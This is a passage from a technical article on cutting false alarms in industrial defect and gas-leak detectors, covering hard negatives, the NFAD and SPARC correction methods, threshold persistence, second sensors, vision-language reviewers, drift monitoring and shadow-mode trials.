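Hard negatives are harmless examples that closely resemble the event, such as steam clips in a gas detector's training set. The detector in the earlier example flagged 20% of frames with steam, and cold weather raised its overall false-positive rate to 2.1%. If training on hard negatives reduced the rate on steam to 2%, the overall rate would fall to 0.3%. This requires collecting and labelling the clips, and the model may also learn to ignore gas mixed with steam.

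Anomaly detectors benefit from varied examples too. While building SuperAD, Zhang and colleagues found that randomly chosen reference images led to many false positives on jelly, vials and wall plugs, because some normal patterns had no match in those images. They instead chose 16 images per product that covered as many different patterns as possible. They report fewer false positives but give no count.

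Augmentation creates extra training images by changing brightness, colour or sharpness. It takes little effort, but a detector that handles these artificial changes may still fail on real ones. FiCo, a detector designed for distribution shift, adds filtering and compensation steps to Reverse Distillation. In tests by Cao and colleagues on the aircraft engine blades in AeBAD-S, it had an AUROC of 75.7%, compared with 81.1% for ordinary Reverse Distillation. Different settings might have narrowed the gap.

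Developers can also simulate entire events, such as gas leaks. For SimGas, Guo and colleagues placed computer-generated gas plumes over real and artificial backgrounds. The software records where it draws the gas, so nobody has to outline it by hand. But the team removed three videos in which strong, localised wind scattered the plume, because they considered such wind rare. Gusts around tanks and buildings could produce similar plumes at a working plant.

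The same software could generate images of steam labelled as harmless. But if it rendered steam and gas the same way, a model could tell them apart only by accidental differences between the images, so the simulation would have to reproduce how droplets evaporate and how each plume absorbs infrared. Synthetic glare is easier to generate, but its usefulness also depends on how closely it matches glare from the real lamp and surface.

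### Do the gains carry over to new sites?

Tests on familiar scenes can greatly overstate how well a model will work elsewhere. Guo and colleagues cite FgSegNet v2, a network that outlines moving objects. Its F1 score was 98% when its training included labelled frames from the test videos, but only 37% on unseen videos.

Some gas datasets have the same weakness. *Invisible Gas Detection* (2024) introduced Gas-DB, a set of 1,293 paired images from a thermal camera and an ordinary one. According to Guo and colleagues, a model that combined both types of image achieved 56.5% overlap with the hand-drawn gas outlines, but frames from the same video could appear in both training and test data. The score may therefore be lower at a new site.

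A fairer test holds out whole sites. With footage from five plants, developers would train on four and test on the fifth, repeating the process until each plant has been the test site. If hard negatives from four plants don't reduce false alarms at the fifth, they may still be worth using at the plants they came from, since a fixed camera only has to work in one place. But every new camera would then need its own hard negatives, including some from winter.

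### Removing lighting effects: NFAD

Retraining is not the only way to make a model less sensitive to lighting. NFAD, the method of Cao and colleagues, removes the feature directions that change with lighting or background, although defects partly use the same directions. It works as follows:

1. A fixed network, the teacher, converts each patch of an image into features at four depths. A second network, the student, learns to predict these features from normal images in which 40% of the patches are hidden.
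2. By altering normal images, the software finds at each depth the nuisance subspace *V* described earlier, which contains the 32 directions in which lighting and background move the teacher's features most.
3. For a new image, the software removes the part of the teacher's and student's features that lies in *V*. This has the same effect as correcting their difference, the residual *r*:

   *r*′ = *r* − *VV*<sup>T</sup>*r*

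4. It compares the corrected features patch by patch, averages the results over the four depths and smooths them into a map, from which it scores the image.
5. To locate a defect, it uses a gentler correction. It leaves alone the quarter of directions that normally vary only in small areas, and removes less of the others if the residual is already concentrated in a few patches.

The last step uses the participation ratio, which measures how widely the response *e* is spread over *P* patches:

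*φ* = (Σ*e*)² / (*P* × Σ*e*²)

*φ* is 1 if 100 patches respond equally and 0.01 if only one of them responds. If *φ* is typically 0.5 for normal images, the software would apply the correction at full strength in the first case and at 2% in the second.

NFAD reached an AUROC of 91.0% on AeBAD-S, 4.3 percentage points higher than the same detector without the correction (86.7%). Most of that gain does not depend on step 2, because the detector still scored 90.5% when Cao and colleagues chose the directions from ordinary variation among images.

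The AUROC was 95.6% with new backgrounds, 91.7% with new lighting and 86.0% with new viewpoints. NFAD's artificial changes do not include viewpoint, which may explain the weaker result there. The correction added 0.7 points on both VisA and MVTec AD, where conditions hardly change. Cao and colleagues also tried eight teacher networks, and all improved, by 0.3 to 20 points.

On AeBAD-S, the F1 score at the best possible threshold rose from 87.7% to 91.3%, but flagging every image as defective would already give about 83%, because most test images show defects. A factory would still have to measure how many good parts score above its own threshold.

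The correction takes little computing, but each product needs its own student network. Cao and colleagues did not report how many faint stains or wide, shallow dents the correction removes along with the lighting effects. It is most likely to remove these defects because they can change a surface's appearance in much the same way as a lamp does.

### Calibrating with eight good parts: SPARC

SPARC, the method of Han and colleagues, corrects a detector with two to eight images of good parts from the new batch. At each position in the image, it calculates the average feature vector *μ* and the directions in which the calibration images differ from one another. Eight images can differ in at most seven such directions. For a new feature vector *f*, SPARC removes whatever part of its deviation from the average lies in those directions:

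*f*′ = *f* − *VV*<sup>T</sup>(*f* − *μ*)

Suppose two calibration images have the features (10, 4) and (14, 4) at one position. Their average is (12, 4), and they differ only in the first number. If a new part has the features (15, 9), SPARC changes them to (12, 9). It removes the deviation of 3 in the first number, which resembles the variation among good parts, and leaves the deviation of 5 in the second. For detectors that compare new parts with stored features, SPARC corrects the stored features in the same way.

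Across seven detectors, SPARC raised AUROC on MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S by an average of 13.8 percentage points. PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S. One possible reason is that SPARC may leave in place much of a change that affects all calibration images equally, because such a change does not make them differ from one another. The lighting in MVTec AD 2 varies from image to image, which suits the method better.

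The extra images alone do not explain SPARC's gain. Han and colleagues gave the same eight images to simpler methods that adjust the overall statistics of the features. On three detectors, those methods changed the AUROC by between −0.5 and +1.8 points, compared with +12.9 for SPARC. However, the calibration images could show the same physical scenes as the test images under different lighting. Excluding those scenes made the gains smaller, though they were still positive for most detectors.

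SPARC brought a smaller improvement in locating defects with few false positives. On MVTec AD 2, PatchCore's region overlap score rose only from 19.0% to 20.4%, measured over thresholds that flag at most 5% of normal pixels as defective. On VisA and a fourth dataset, neither of which includes a deliberate distribution shift, SPARC helped some detectors and harmed others.

SPARC needs no retraining, but the parts must appear in the same position in every image, and someone must confirm that the calibration parts are good. The corrected scores also need a new threshold, and eight images are far too few to set one. Deng calculates that even eight additional normal images would only support a claim that the false-positive rate is at most 31%.

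### When a model learns a slow defect

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, often without anyone checking the new images. The model can then adjust as a lamp ages without manual recalibration, but it can also learn to accept a defect that grows slowly.

Suppose a worn tool leaves a scratch that deepens every day, so that its distance from the original good parts grows by 0.5 a day. The detector raises an alarm at a distance of 5 from the nearest stored patch, so without updates it would raise one after ten days. If it stores every part that passes, each day's scratch is only 0.5 from the previous day's. After 20 days, the scratch still scores 0.5, although it lies 10 from the original good parts.

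SPARC's requirement for verified parts reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Han and colleagues replaced some of the eight good calibration images with images of defective parts. The average gain in AUROC remained positive with up to three defective images, but defect localization declined sooner. A defect that develops slowly could affect all eight parts, and an inspector might miss it while it is still faint.

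A factory can guard against this by keeping the original good images and regularly scoring new parts against them as well. It can also run a few known defective parts through the system after each update. If the updated model passes one of them, staff can restore the previous version.

### Thresholds and persistence

After the lamp or material changes, an engineer can reset the threshold using new normal images. The example factory produces the 299 good parts needed for a 1% false-positive rate in about 43 minutes, though checking them takes longer. If the change also makes good and defective parts harder to tell apart, the system will miss more defects at the new threshold.

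Persistence rules ignore brief detections, but they delay real alarms and can hide short events. A common method is to average each score with earlier ones:

new average = *ξ* × old average + (1 − *ξ*) × current score

If *ξ* is 0.9 and the score jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes seven frames to exceed 0.5. That is less than a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second, but more than a minute for a system that checks the scene every 10 seconds.

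*INSPECT* (2026) measured the effect of such averaging on software that checks claims about assembly work in videos. Over 1,315 test cases, averaging reduced the share of false or unproven claims that the software accepted from 5.3% to 1.7%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 42.2% to 32.8%. It therefore removed about two thirds of the false positives and almost a quarter of the correct detections. The proportions could differ for smoke or gas, but a developer who reports only the drop in false positives leaves out the lost detections.

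### Requiring a second sensor

A site can also require two sensors to agree before it raises an alarm. If each has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will give a false positive in 0.01% of checks (1% of 1%).

Steam can affect both sensors at once. Suppose it is present in 2% of checks, and each sensor flags 40% of the checks with steam and 0.2% of the others. Each sensor still flags about 1% of checks overall. But even if the sensors react to steam independently, both flag 16% of the checks with steam, so they agree on a flag in about 0.32% of all checks. If they always react to the same clouds, that rises to about 0.8%. The table applies these rates to 8,640 checks a day.

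| Arrangement | False-positive rate | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 86 |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two sensors, independent reactions to shared steam | 0.32% | 28 |
| Two sensors, same reactions to shared steam | 0.8% | 69 |

Requiring two sensors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false positives but also lowers recall. If each sensor detects 90% of leaks and their misses are independent, only 81% of leaks will trigger both. The site must pay for the second sensor, and a fault in either one can block every alarm.

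The second sensor should therefore have different weaknesses from the first, as the other sensors did in the *MmodalFire* dry-ice test. A point sensor that responds to methane but not to water would help with steam, although it detects a leak only when the wind carries gas to it. An ordinary camera can also help, because it shows a white steam cloud but not methane. However, it shows little in the dark, and a white cloud can also contain methane.

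### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check the first model's alarms before they reach an operator. In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, Qiu and colleagues added a small classifier to reject an anomaly detector's false detections, and the F1 score on one dataset rose from 46% to 78%. They also warn that overly strict filtering may suppress real defects. This happened on the Siemens circuit boards, where second-stage models dismissed 5 to 15% of real defects.

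Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could review alarms without special training. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested them on related tasks, but not on live plant alarms. *Visual Language Model as a Judge for Object Detection in Industrial Diagrams* (2025) proposes using one to find missing or inconsistent detections in drawings of pipes and instruments, which contain no steam or glare. This is meant to relieve human checkers, whose workload can cancel out the time that automation saves.

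*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) tested whether models can detect when a described object is absent from an image. When the image showed a different object of the same category, a vision-language model answering with a plain yes or no correctly rejected 91% of the descriptions, and a specially trained checker rejected 87%. None of the methods was reliable on a separate stress test.

Suppose a reviewer rejected 91% of the example factory's 100 daily false calls but also 5% of its 9.5 correct ones. About nine of each would remain, so precision would rise from 8.7% to 50%. This assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same throughout the factory. A reviewer that rejected every harmless stain but accepted every cloud of steam would work well on the production line but would not help beside a steam vent.

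Other tests show how a reviewer can add errors. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examined a Qwen model that looked for people at risk of being struck on construction sites. The model raised 263 false alarms on images where the objects were far apart. In 154 of them (59%), its internal signals correctly represented the objects and the distance, but it still answered "hazard". When the researchers removed the descriptive words from the question, the model defaulted to "hazard" whatever the image showed.

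A gas-alarm reviewer could make the same mistake if the question mentions a leak and the image shows a valve with steam behind it. Developers can test for this by asking about images of the same valve when nothing is leaking.

A reviewer can also accept false claims that it is supposed to catch. In *INSPECT*, a general vision-language model identified none of 20 false claims about assembly work as false, while the specially trained checker identified 11. The sample is small, but it suggests that the general model would have been a poor filter for that task.

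Another drawback is speed. LangGas, the system that searches for "white steam", uses a vision-language model and processes only two or three frames a second on a professional graphics card, or one on a cheaper card. Guo and colleagues consider this sufficient for industrial monitoring. A plant with 33 cameras would probably have to share one such model among them and run it only after a first detector raises an alarm. The model could then remove false positives but not find leaks that the first detector missed.

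### Monitoring drift

Staff can detect drift by tracking the scores of all parts, including those that pass. The example factory's 100 daily false calls would typically vary by about ten by chance. If scores rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, the count would increase to about 130. The average score would show the change more clearly, because the rise is about ten times the average's normal daily variation. This assumes that the parts are independent, and differences between batches would make the drift harder to see.

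A drop in scores matters as much as a rise, but neither shows whether the camera or the product has changed. Staff can find out by photographing the same good part every shift. If its score rises, the lamp, lens or camera has probably changed. If its score stays the same while those of new parts rise, the product is the more likely cause.

The monitor will raise false alarms of its own. If it checks 50 cameras once a day and reports any change of more than three standard deviations, chance alone will produce about one report a week.

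### Shadow running and rejected alarms

Before launch, a site can run the system in shadow mode, recording alarms without sending them to operators. Staff investigate each alarm, adjust the system, and then measure its false-alarm rate over a separate period, because the rate would look too low if measured over the same weeks used for adjustment. Shadow mode also keeps operators from losing trust in a system that still needs adjustment, since trust recovers slowly.

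Quiet running delays full protection by weeks or months, and the site gets little protection while staff check alarms. Staff have to check each alarm quickly, because steam may clear before they arrive. Quiet running doesn't measure recall, so the trial should include controlled releases or parts with known defects.

After launch, the system should log the video, score, threshold, weather and operator's reason for each dismissed alarm. These records show which cameras and conditions cause the most false alarms, and they provide hard negatives for training. But some dismissed alarms may be real. If operators confirmed seven leaks and dismissed 300 alarms, three of which were also leaks, three of the ten real leaks would be labelled harmless in the training set. A second person should therefore recheck a sample of the dismissed alarms, ideally with another instrument.

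### Counting alarms before and after

Few public reports from working sites give both false alarms and missed events before and after a change. Each factory result described earlier lacks part of this evidence. Kogileru and colleagues worked from recorded measurements, Pathak gives no absolute rate of false rejects, and Siemens does not report how many defects its software missed.

Even a site with good records can misread them. A drop from 60 false alarms in one month to 30 in the next is about three times the variation expected from chance, if the alarms are independent, but a drop from six to three could easily be chance. Staff are also most likely to try a remedy after an unusually bad month, when the next month would probably be better even without it.

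A site with many cameras can avoid part of this problem by applying the remedy to a random half of them and comparing the two halves over the same weeks, so that the weather affects both. To find out whether the remedy also hides real events, staff would have to stage the same controlled releases in front of both halves.
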